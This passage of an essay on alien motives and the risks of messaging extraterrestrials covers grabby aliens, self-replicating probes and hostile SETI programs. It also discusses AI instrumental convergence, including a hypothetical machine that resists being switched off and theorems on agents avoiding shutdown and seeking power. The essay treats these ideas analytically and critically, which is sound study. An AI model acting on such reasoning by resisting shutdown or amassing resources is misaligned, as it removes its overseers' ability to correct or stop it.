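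Other selection arguments predict the opposite. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who thought that the distances between stars would confine every civilisation to limited resources, so only those that gave up material growth would survive. The galaxy would then fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Sagan similarly argued that aggressive species destroy themselves. Both arguments could be right about most civilisations without affecting Hanson's, because an expander that survives has new resources and a growing number of settlements. Resource limits or self-destruction would have to stop virtually all expanders to keep them from dominating.

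The assumption about free colonies is easier to challenge. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete. A civilisation that kept firm control of its first colonies could forbid the race to the front, but it would have to act before the fastest colonists left because it could not easily catch them afterwards.

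### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) apply a simpler model to the whole universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents new civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. They argue that selection has often favoured colonising behaviour on Earth, and that "individual motives are mostly irrelevant" to such effects.

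The model's only three parameters are the speed of expansion, how often grabby civilisations appear, and how their chance of appearing rises with time. The third is based on the idea that life must pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance.

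Humans seem to have arisen early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer, so most advanced life should appear far in the future if planets around those stars are suitable. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so a species that finds the sky empty must have arisen before then.

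"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper argues that we don't see these civilisations because they expand at more than half the speed of light, which leaves little time between their light reaching us and their arrival.

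If grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, the model implies that quiet civilisations are rare too, unless very few of them become grabby. With a middle estimate for the hard steps and a million-year lifetime for quiet civilisations, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one for us to expect that even one other had ever existed in our galaxy, and more than ten million for us to expect another there now.

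These figures are much less certain than the general selection argument. The evidence that grabby aliens exist is our apparent earliness, which depends on the hard-steps model and on small, long-lived stars being good places for life. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps model. If they are right, we may not be early, and the sky could look empty because nobody has expanded.

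### Probes that last and messages that spread

The same reasoning applies to alien technology. In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, the astronomer Avi Loeb argues that we are more likely to meet alien technology than alien organisms, because organisms did not evolve to survive trips between stars. He expects that the technology we meet first will probably be the kind that lasts long, repairs itself, multiplies quickly and travels fast, and he calls this "a sort of Darwinian evolution by natural selection".

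Objects can become common by lasting, though, without multiplying. Loeb also compares alien debris to plastic bottles that have collected on the ocean. Bottles are common because they don't decay, even though they don't reproduce and have no drive to persist. Similarly, a dead probe could be the most common kind of alien object and reveal little about what its makers wanted. Only probes that copy themselves would be under selection to get better at spreading.

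Loeb ends by comparing an encounter to a gunfight that the first to draw might win. The argument about persistence doesn't support this, because probes could fill the galaxy by landing on asteroids and ignoring any civilisations they passed.

Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, extends the argument to signals. A message could contain plans for a simple computer, a program to run on it, and bait, such as a promise of medical knowledge or power over rivals. If the receivers ran the program, it might take control of their planet and use its resources to send the same message onwards, spreading from one civilisation to the next like a virus.

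Turchin estimates that humanity uses about one hundred-millionth of its resources to send messages to aliens, and that an infected civilisation would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. Messages might also evolve. If civilisations are typically 100 million light years apart and the first arose five billion years ago, a message could have been copied 50 times in succession, and the messages best at getting receivers to run them would be the most common.

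The figure of ten million assumes that every healthy civilisation devotes as small a share of its resources to sending messages as we do. If they typically devoted a thousand times that share, one infected civilisation would match only 10,000 of them. The attack also requires that the program is small enough to transmit, that ships are slow enough for sending messages to be worthwhile, and that new civilisations keep appearing that are naive enough to run the program. Turchin accepts that this combination is not very probable, but thinks the possibility of extinction justifies precautions, such as never running a program that arrives in a message.

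### Accurate copies and faulty ones

The ten expanders in the example can dominate as long as their settlements keep doing what the founders did. Hanson's frontier also requires hastier colonists to keep appearing and to pass on their haste. Machines that copied themselves accurately enough might never produce such colonists.

Suppose each new settlement has a one in a million chance of a change in its goals that the settlements it founds will inherit. A single line of 20 settlements has only a 0.002% chance of such a change. But the expanders establish about 10.5 million settlements in total, so we would expect about ten such changes, and an altered settlement that spread faster than the rest could eventually lead the expansion. If the chance were one in a trillion, there would probably be no such changes.

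*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) considers it reasonable to assume that designed probes would be at least as well protected against harmful mutations as organisms are. The number of generations also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas long-range settlement needs few. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a plan in which one planetary system sends a probe directly to every galaxy it can reach, and each probe then makes copies of itself to send to the stars there. Such an expansion could be enormous and still preserve its founders' goals.

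In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Walton, an Earth scientist, doubts that any expanding machine civilisation could avoid evolving. Even if it copied itself perfectly, its distant regions would come to know different things, because signals between them would take thousands of years. They would also have to adapt to different materials and energy sources. Walton infers that only a civilisation that never expanded could stay the same.

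This shows that the machines would come to differ, but not that they would pass on their differences. A probe could learn to mine an unusual asteroid and still give its copies the original plans. Distance is more of a problem for a civilisation that lets its colonies revise their own goals, because no central authority could keep those revisions consistent.

Copying errors could also limit expansion. Some writers have suggested that mutated probes would eat the others and keep their numbers down. In the usual mathematical model of predators and prey, foxes starve when they have eaten most of the rabbits, the rabbits recover, and both populations rise and fall. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutated probe could still build copies from rock and metal. When they add this to the model, the mutants wipe out the original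 probes and then multiply about as fast as the originals would have, so the galaxy still fills with probes, though not the kind their designers intended.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers errors in the machinery rather than the plans. A slightly inaccurate factory builds a slightly worse one, and the errors accumulate over generations. In Kowald's deliberately simple model, each generation works 95% as well as the last, and a probe that falls below 10% can't reproduce. Since 0.95^45 is just under 0.1, the line fails after 45 generations. If stars are five light years apart, it spreads no further than 225 light years.

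Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid this, but thinks they would have no reason to, because the results would arrive long after they were dead. That may be true of most engineers. But if even one civilisation built the more accurate probes, through excessive caution or because its members lived for a million years, those probes would continue after all the others had stopped. Selection would favour them, so Kowald's explanation works only if no civilisation builds them.

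### Where expansion stops

Other limits are harder for a single exception to escape. The physicist Geoffrey Landis suggested that ships might have a limited range and that some colonies might choose not to found others, which could leave large regions empty. A small difference in colonies' willingness to found others can decide whether an expansion dies out locally or fills a galaxy. If each colony founds 0.9 more on average, a line that starts with one colony averages about ten in total, but if each founds 1.1, the line may keep growing indefinitely.

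Expansion may also stop being worthwhile before a civilisation runs out of stars to visit. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that visiting many thousands of similar small stars would probably teach a civilisation little new, and that a vast number of intelligent probes might become dangerous to their makers. But these reasons wouldn't stop a civilisation that gains something other than knowledge from each new star, or one that has already lost control of its probes.

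Every expansion eventually fills the space available. At the rate in the example, the ten expanders would occupy 100 billion systems, roughly a galaxy, after about 33 doublings. Founding settlements quickly would then no longer be an advantage, and selection might favour skill at defending or seizing territory. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilisations would fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet.

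Expanders, like Brin's rabbits, needn't be hostile. Hanson's frontier colonists don't look for enemies, since a war would slow them down, though they might take something we need.

Competition could also favour species that are hard to detect. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that life may be common but that conspicuous species tend to attract predators, leaving a galaxy of species that others can't easily see. Some may have survived without choosing to hide, because they lacked the initiative to announce themselves or because nobody recognised them as alive.

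Kent admits that a predator attacking a noisy planet would make itself conspicuous too, so fear of a third party might deter it and the noisy planet would survive. Kent replies that selection need only make conspicuous species much rarer, not eliminate them, and that even a peaceful species might silence a noisy neighbour to avoid drawing attention to the area. There is no direct evidence for any of this, but it does show that "whatever spreads becomes common" is incomplete, because the outcome depends on how fast something spreads minus how fast others destroy it.

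### What the empty sky rules out

The example cannot describe our galaxy's distant past. Ten civilisations that doubled their territory every million years would fill the galaxy in about 35 million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Yet Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars that found nothing absorbing even 1% of any star's light and re-emitting it as heat. If expanders would dominate wherever they existed, the lack of such signs means there are probably few of them.

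Kipping extends this inference beyond our galaxy with a model that has only a launch rate, a speed and a starting date. The fraction of galaxies that an expansion has filled is f = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the average number of expansions that would have reached a given galaxy by now. X is proportional to the launch rate, so a tenfold increase in launches that raises X from about 0.7 to about 6.9 raises the filled fraction from half to 99.9%.

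Very few launches are needed to fill half the universe. If probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies is enough. At close to the speed of light, one per billion will do.

The lack of expanders around us may not mean that nobody has launched anything, because expanders might prevent species like ours from arising in the space they control. We would then find ourselves in an empty region even if most of the universe were full. Kipping shows that how full we should expect the universe to be depends on a disputed question about how to reason from our own existence. One approach gives more weight to universes with more observers. If observers and launches become common together, the number of observers is proportional to X·e^(−X), where e^(−X) is the fraction of the universe that is still empty. This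 number is highest when X = 1 and the universe is about 63% full. Another approach gives us hardly any reason to think the universe is empty rather than nearly full.

Expanders could also be present but inconspicuous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calculates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large solar collector in space could supply in a few hours. A civilisation could put one near every star within 100 light years without doing anything we would notice. We might still expect to find a probe in our solar system. Kowald mentions that NASA's Dawn spacecraft found none at Vesta or Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, but most of the solar system has not been searched closely enough to reveal a small machine.

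### A signal, a probe and a listener

What we can infer from selection among civilisations depends on how contact happens. If we detect a signal, the sender is likely to be unusually loud, but not necessarily unusually widespread. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that astronomers often discover extreme cases first. For example, giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye but fewer than 1% of all stars.

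A source that is 10,000 times as bright can be seen from 100 times as far away, and so across a million times the volume. Civilisations that are loud for only a millionth of the time, on average, could therefore make up half of those we detect if they are 10,000 times as bright during that time. Kipping suggests that the first civilisation we find may be unstable or dying, and notes that the brightest signal our own could produce would come from a global nuclear war. A signal from such a civilisation would be poor evidence of a drive to expand. A message with a program attached would be more worrying, for the reasons Turchin gives.

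Loeb's argument is strongest for a probe that arrives here. Such a probe has crossed interstellar space and lasted long enough for us to find it, and if it can copy itself, it probably belongs to a line that has copied itself many times. We would have good reason to expect more probes, but we would not know whether this one wanted anything from us or whether its makers were still alive.

A civilisation can receive our message without being loud or having travelled anywhere. In the example, a randomly chosen occupied system almost certainly belongs to an expander, but we send messages mostly to nearby stars, and a fast expander that had reached those stars would probably have reached us as well. Nobody seems to have settled our solar system, which makes it more likely that any neighbours are stay-at-homes or expanders that have stalled. This reassurance is weakest for neighbours we would not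 have noticed, such as a civilisation that spreads with small probes or one of Kent's quiet predators. It also doesn't cover civilisations beyond the target star, since a radio beam continues past it.

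## Whether any capable intelligence would seek survival and resources

A civilisation that never evolved, or that has lost every desire evolution gave it, might still have goals. Whatever they are, it could probably achieve them better if it survived and had plenty of energy. It might therefore protect itself and gather resources without feeling fear or greed, and humans could be an obstacle.

The idea that any capable intelligence would seek survival and resources comes from work on artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two claims that are easy to confuse.

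The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a highly intelligent machine could want only to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are common.

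The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things help achieve many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom suggests survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

We can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks great intelligence always brings benevolence rejects orthogonality, but could still expect benevolent aliens to gather energy, because helping others takes energy. The argument for danger uses both claims. If orthogonality is true, a very intelligent civilisation might not care about us, and if convergence is true, it might still have a reason to take what we need.

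Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They differ from drives such as thirst. Bostrom notes that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An instrumental reason to do something also disappears when doing it no longer serves the goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control.

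### A task of centuries and a task of one day

Suppose a machine's only goal is to measure a star's brightness every day for 500 years. If it has a 0.5% chance of breaking down for good each year, its chance of finishing is about 8%. If it cuts the yearly risk to 0.05% by gathering spare parts, building a shield and securing a second energy supply, its chance of finishing rises to about 78%. The machine therefore has a strong reason to protect itself, even if it doesn't fear death, and to stop anyone who wants to switch it off.

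A second machine, just as intelligent, has to make one measurement by this evening. At the same yearly risk, its chance of breaking down today is about 1 in 73,000, so even perfect protection would hardly help. Building a shield might also make it miss its deadline. Once it has made the measurement, it has no reason to avoid being dismantled.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation includes this condition, since it starts from a goal that extends into the future. Even the first machine doesn't have to preserve itself if a reliable successor could pursue its goal. Bostrom expects that software agents able to copy themselves might care more about their goals continuing than about any one body.

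It is less clear how much the first machine would take. It might take more than the few solar panels a telescope seems to need. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips and which, having made them, keeps acquiring resources to check the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine continues as long as it has nothing better to do and acquiring the resources doesn't set back anything else it values. Similarly, a civilisation that cared only about its home planet could use other stars to build defences for it. This possibility is a good reply to Ćirković, who describes city-state civilisations that stay near home because they no longer want an empire.

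The reply assumes an agent that pursues every improvement, however small. A machine satisfied with a 99% chance of success would stop much sooner. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what counts as promoting a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, almost every resource promotes almost every goal, but many of these increases will be too small to help predict what anyone does.

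### Lane's watchful civilisation

The most detailed application of convergence to aliens is Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, which argues that scientists should treat alien activity on Earth as a reasonable hypothesis. Lane wants a theory of alien behaviour that doesn't assume aliens are like us, and starts from these premises:

- A civilisation acts as a unified agent in its dealings with outsiders, even if it has internal divisions.
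- It is rational, at least in the sense that flexible, high-level thinking partly shapes its behaviour.
- It has ultimate goals. We can't know what they are, but survival and resources would help it achieve them.
- It is much older and more capable than we are, and probably thinks far ahead because its members live for a very long time.

Lane infers that such a civilisation would try to remove threats to its existence and to gather information. It would seek information rather than materials because it could make almost anything at home with fewer resources than it would need to bring it from another star. A planet with life and culture, however, would keep producing facts, ideas and art that were available nowhere else. Lane therefore expects hidden probes to watch inhabited planets and to "terminate" a civilisation, which would not necessarily mean killing everyone, once the danger it poses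 exceeds the value of the information it can still provide.

The argument about threats draws on the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. In the novel, civilisations can't be sure of one another's intentions, a weak civilisation can become powerful very quickly, and whoever attacks first has a big advantage, so each one hides and attacks any others it finds. Lane notes that a civilisation interested only in its own safety would have destroyed us long ago, before we had radio. Watchers might have spared us because they also wanted information, but we might also have survived because nobody is watching.

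Bostrom uses the same thesis to predict that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would send out self-copying probes and colonise everything within reach, since one successful probe could start the process with few resources. Lane expects little colonisation, because an enemy that discovered one colony could then find the rest. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about rivals, and Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand how the possibility of other powerful agents would change the reasoning. Even if all advanced civilisations want to survive and acquire resources, we can't infer whether they will fill the galaxy or hide.

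### Does a civilisation act as one agent?

Lane's argument relies heavily on the premise of a unified agent, because a civilisation can have a policy of watching and terminating only if something in it can adopt that policy and keep to it. Lane's reason for the premise is that without it there would be "too many degrees of speculative freedom" to frame a useful theory, but the premise's usefulness isn't evidence that it is true.

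In another paper, *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane compares civilisations to corporations and governments, which can act as one despite internal disputes. But a planet usually has many of these, and ours doesn't act as one agent in dealing with extraterrestrials. For example, a few people have sent messages into space while other scientists asked them to stop.

Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, gives a better reason to expect unity. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial superintelligence, and that such a system would become a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If he is right, the most advanced civilisations might fit Lane's premise much better than we do. But his argument applies forecasts about AI on Earth to other planets. Distance is also a problem, because parts of a singleton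 that are light years apart can't consult one another before acting.

A civilisation that doesn't fit the premise would be harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. For example, a faction might attack us even if the majority would have left us alone.

Whether a civilisation plans over long periods is a separate question, which depends partly on how much it discounts the future. If it gives events 1% less weight for each year of delay, a threat 1,000 years away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as the same threat today. At 0.01% a year, it still counts for about 90% as much. Lane expects low rates because long-lived individuals have more reason to care about the distant future. This seems plausible, but nations can last for centuries under governments that rarely look beyond the next few years, so lasting a long time and planning far ahead don't always go together.

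### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known attempt to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

In a very small example, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Switching off is best in two of the six, and entering the room is best in the other four, only because the room leads to two final states instead of one. With three alternatives to switching off, staying on is best in three quarters of the assignments, and with k alternatives,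 in k/(k + 1) of them.

Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. If the options that follow one choice include a copy of those that follow another, the first choice is at least as good under most ways of shuffling the rewards. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so keeping options open counts as seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result for one toy environment from at least half of the shuffled rewards to at least three quarters. It also suggests that dying immediately would be best for the video-game character Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

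These theorems apply to agents that always choose optimally, in environments with finitely many states and the right symmetries. The general result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so it describes the 500-year machine much better than the one-day machine. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

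Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this gap is serious, because agents may not pursue power even when it is useful to them, and those that do may not pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An alien civilisation could likewise find our planet useful but leave it alone because of its other values.

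Thorstad also questions the counting of states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most shuffled rewards favour going there. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all this sheep-counting as much the same thing, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and shutdown can't be unattractive just because it is only one state.

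He adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, regardless of what shuffled versions of those rewards would favour. Similarly, our knowing almost nothing about aliens' goals doesn't mean that those goals came from a random draw. Evolution, culture or a designer might have made some goals much more common than others.

### When more power is hard to define

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in a more general setting. He considers agents that choose the option with the best expected result by their own standards. If staying alive lets such an agent bring about any outcome its death would have, and others too, then survival can't leave it worse off. Free information can't either, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney thinks the case for resources is a bit weaker, because it assumes they help with any goal. In practice,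 getting any of the three usually means giving something up.

Tarsney proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what it wants. For example, suppose a civilisation faces four possible futures. One technology would let it rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another would let it raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The first is more useful if the civilisation only wants to avoid one of the futures, and the second is more useful if it only wants to bring one about.

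| Civilisation | Chance of a good future with the first technology | Chance of a good future with the second technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three futures are good | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: only one future is good | 33% | 50% |

The first civilisation should choose the first technology and the second civilisation should choose the second, so no single ranking of the technologies by power would predict both choices.

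An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it wants. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's framework would find that attractive, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many powerful agents, where seizing power is risky and means giving up other things, he thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

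In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires they have. They would also lean towards keeping more choices available, which can make the future less predictable, and Gallow doesn't know which tendency would be stronger in a given case. A civilisation deciding what to do about us would face this conflict, because destroying us would make its future more predictable but would also rule out any later choices involving us.

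If agents tend to keep their desires, machines that start with their makers' motives may keep them. A machine that starts out wanting conquest, for example, has a reason to protect that desire, because it will conquer less if it stops wanting to. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to make itself trustworthy to partners. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

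### Would conflict be the cheapest option?

Naudé uses a simple game to argue that an alien civilisation should attack Earth if we broadcast. Earth either stays silent or broadcasts. If it broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys Earth and gives the aliens a positive payoff, because it removes a possible future threat. Every other outcome gives both sides zero. The aliens will therefore strike if Earth broadcasts, so Earth should stay silent.

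The aliens strike because of how Naudé sets the payoffs. In his game, peaceful contact is worthless, and an attack has no downside and always succeeds. He mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's location to others, but he leaves this risk out of the payoffs. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that we would eventually destroy the aliens if they left us alone, and a 1 in 100 chance that attacking us would lead a stronger civilisation to destroy them. Attacking would then be ten times as dangerous for them as doing nothing. If the numbers were reversed, attacking would be safer. We don't know either number, so the game can't show that conflict is the rational choice.

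Lane supports the idea of a decisive response by quoting US vice president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that the government had to treat a 1% chance of terrorists getting help with a nuclear weapon "as a certainty". This shows how frightened people reason, but an agent that weighed its options carefully would give a 1% chance only the weight of a 1% chance. In Lane's own scenario, aliens could also take the easier option of watching us and intervening only if we become dangerous.

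Naudé also argues that civilisations compete to colonise the galaxy because resources are finite and natural selection may favour those that expand. That may be right, but it relies on selection among civilisations, so it doesn't independently support the claim that any capable intelligence would behave this way.

In Nautilus, Schneider warns about alien AI partly because it could be far more intelligent and durable than biological aliens and have goals that conflict with those of biological life. Greater intelligence and durability would make it better able to harm us, but they wouldn't give it a motive. Bostrom's account of machine goals gives some support to the claim that its goals could conflict with ours. He would expect an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about loyalty or reputation if its species was social. An artificial mind need not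 care about any of these for their own sake. It might lack our vengefulness, but it might also lack the scruples that, in Thorstad's example, keep him from robbing banks. Schneider adds that an alien AI that isn't conscious might not value conscious life as we do.

I think this makes machine aliens harder to predict than evolved aliens, with both better and worse possibilities. It doesn't show that they are more dangerous on average. Schneider herself says a truly advanced civilisation would probably have no interest in us. That would be reassuring if it stayed away, but less so if it came here for something else. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox (2018)* compares an expanding civilisation to a construction crew that has nothing against ants but demolishes an anthill because it has no incentive to protect it.

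### Intelligence without unified goals

Some capable systems might not be agents. A planet-sized library, for example, could give excellent answers to any question but do nothing between questions. It could explain how to build a fleet of probes without having any preference about whether they are built. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a model by the engineer Eric Drexler in which advanced AI consists of services and need not be an agent that seeks power, though there may be pressures towards it becoming one. The library would still be dangerous if its users were dangerous, and it might acquire goals if someone asked it to carry out its own plans.

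A loose collective could be very intelligent without having any overall aim. Bostrom imagines software minds that swap memories and skills so freely that they form a "functional soup" in which it is hard to pick out separate persons. He suggests that we might still be able to identify lasting goals. If we couldn't, the collective would have no goals for survival or resources to serve. It could still use up a lot of resources, just as humans have warmed the Earth's climate although hardly anyone set out to do so. We might be able to predict its effects from its growth and energy use, but not by asking what it would be rational for it to want.

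The ocean in Lem's *Solaris* is harder to classify. It keeps its planet in a stable orbit around two suns, which looks like self-preservation, but people have studied it for generations without agreeing on whether it has any purposes. It might regulate the orbit much as a bacterium swims towards sugar, without representing a future in which the planet survives. If so, we couldn't infer that it would defend itself against a threat it had never met. If it does have goals, they might concern only its own thoughts and require no resources from other stars. The ocean also torments human visitors with living copies of people they remember, and the visitors can't tell whether it means to hurt them, help them or affect them at all.

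### How much of the Darwinian case it replaces

For civilisations that have lasting goals, instrumental convergence makes premise 1 unnecessary, because it doesn't matter whether natural selection, an engineer or a long process of self-editing produced those goals. It also replaces part of premise 2, because such a civilisation would have reasons to survive and gather resources even without strong drives, although it might give up both when they stopped serving its goals.

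Convergence is most useful as a replacement for premise 4. An appetite can fade once natural selection stops maintaining it, but an agent can work out at any time that it needs energy. The transition from organisms to machines is therefore less reassuring than Rees and Livio suggest, at least if the machines are planners with ambitious goals.

Convergence is a much weaker replacement for premise 3. It does not imply xenophobia, cruelty or a wish for status. The civilisation's interests would conflict with ours only if we had something it needed or seemed likely to threaten it. Even then, it might prefer to watch us, avoid us or get what it wanted elsewhere.

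Premise 5 is still necessary, and it now affects what a civilisation would want as well as what it could do. If Tarsney is right, seeking power is most tempting to agents with a good chance of getting nearly all of it, so a civilisation that could easily overpower everyone within reach would have more reason to try than one surrounded by equals.

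## What uncertainty about alien motives means for sending messages

Someone who loses confidence in the Darwinian expectation has less reason to fear who might hear us, but perhaps not much less. Suppose they think a civilisation we reached would have an 18% chance of being dangerous if the expectation is right and a 2% chance if it is wrong. If they give the expectation a 50% chance of being right, the overall chance of danger is 10%. If their confidence drops to 10%, the chance of danger drops to 3.6%. Even at zero confidence it would be 2%, because aliens might harm us for reasons other than evolved drives.

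### Harm without hostility

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) sort the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. We might benefit just from learning that aliens exist, or they might teach us science and help us avoid a global catastrophe. Contact would be neutral if we never noticed them, or if we found them but couldn't use what they told us. Most of the scenarios are harmful, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. They don't estimate probabilities, and they call for a formal risk analysis to do so.

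Several of the harmful scenarios do not depend on a hostile motive. Visitors could bring a disease or an invasive species. Alien germs might be unable to infect us, but if they could, we would have no immunity. They could also do great damage by infecting only our crops. A benevolent civilisation could lose control of an artificial intelligence or a fleet of self-replicating probes. Even a friendly message could hurt us if we misused the biology it taught us or contact with a far superior culture demoralised our own.

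Aliens could also harm us deliberately for unselfish reasons. Baum and colleagues describe a universalist civilisation, which values all lives equally. It might conclude that Earth's resources could support more lives without us, or that we would grow into a threat to other civilisations. Partly for this reason, the researchers advise against looking like a rapidly expanding species and suggest limiting first messages to simple mathematics.

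Not all of these harms count against METI. A runaway probe could reach us whether or not we transmit, so a message might add nothing to that danger. Disease would require a visit, which a message might prompt. Harmful information would require only a reply, which METI's senders hope to receive.

### A war that neither side wants

Two civilisations that both prefer peace might still attack each other. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) starts from a problem of translation. People learn an unknown language by watching how its speakers use words in particular situations. Civilisations that only exchange radio signals share no situations, and they may wait centuries between replies. They might recognise each other's prime numbers, but neither could be sure that the other had promised not to attack.

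Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think this could lead to a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which each side attacks because it fears that the other will. A small game with invented numbers illustrates the trap. Each civilisation either holds back or strikes, and the table gives the value of the result to the one choosing:

| Choice | If the other holds back | If the other strikes |
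|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −100 |
| Strike | 5 | −50 |

Peace is the best result for both, so neither would attack a neighbour it knew to be peaceful. But if the other side strikes with probability p, holding back is worth 10 − 110p on average and striking is worth 5 − 55p. Striking is better once p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose each side thinks the other has a 5% chance of being hostile by nature and, if peaceful, a 5% chance of striking out of fear. Each then sees a 9.75% chance of being attacked, so both strike. Game theorists call striking the risk-dominant strategy here, which roughly means it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to strike or not.

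The astrophysicist Brian Koberlein gives the Cold War as an example of a Hobbesian trap. The superpowers could at least translate each other's statements and watch each other's missiles, which would be much harder across light years. But a Hobbesian trap requires two sides that can hurt each other. Humanity can't attack another planetary system, so the trap would apply only if a civilisation that heard from us feared what we might become.

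Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that people underestimate the danger of contact, and that even spreading the location of an alien civilisation would be risky. In the later *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many we haven't seen, and that their presence could keep the two sides out of the trap. Fear of these onlookers might deter a strike, for example. If a strike had a 10% chance of provoking a third civilisation to destroy the attacker, and this counted as a loss of 100, striking would be worth 10 less in every case and would be the better choice only if p were above 27%.

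### The debate at Cato Unbound

*SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, Brin's opening essay in a 2014 debate at Cato Unbound, argued that nobody should transmit before a broad public discussion including historians, biologists and other specialists as well as astronomers. Brin's model was the moratorium that geneticists once accepted while they worked out safety procedures. Brin thought this moratorium had hardly slowed their research. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute feared that any such discussion would end in a permanent ban, because nobody could prove that transmitting was risk-free.

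Only one of the four contributors, Douglas Vakoch, favoured transmitting. SETI has usually left the sending to older civilisations, which presumably have more experience of composing messages. Vakoch pointed out that they should also be better at deciphering them, so the two sides might understand each other sooner if we wrote first. They might even know about us already and be following a rule that lets them answer a deliberate message but not stray broadcasts. Delaying our message would also delay any reply to our descendants.

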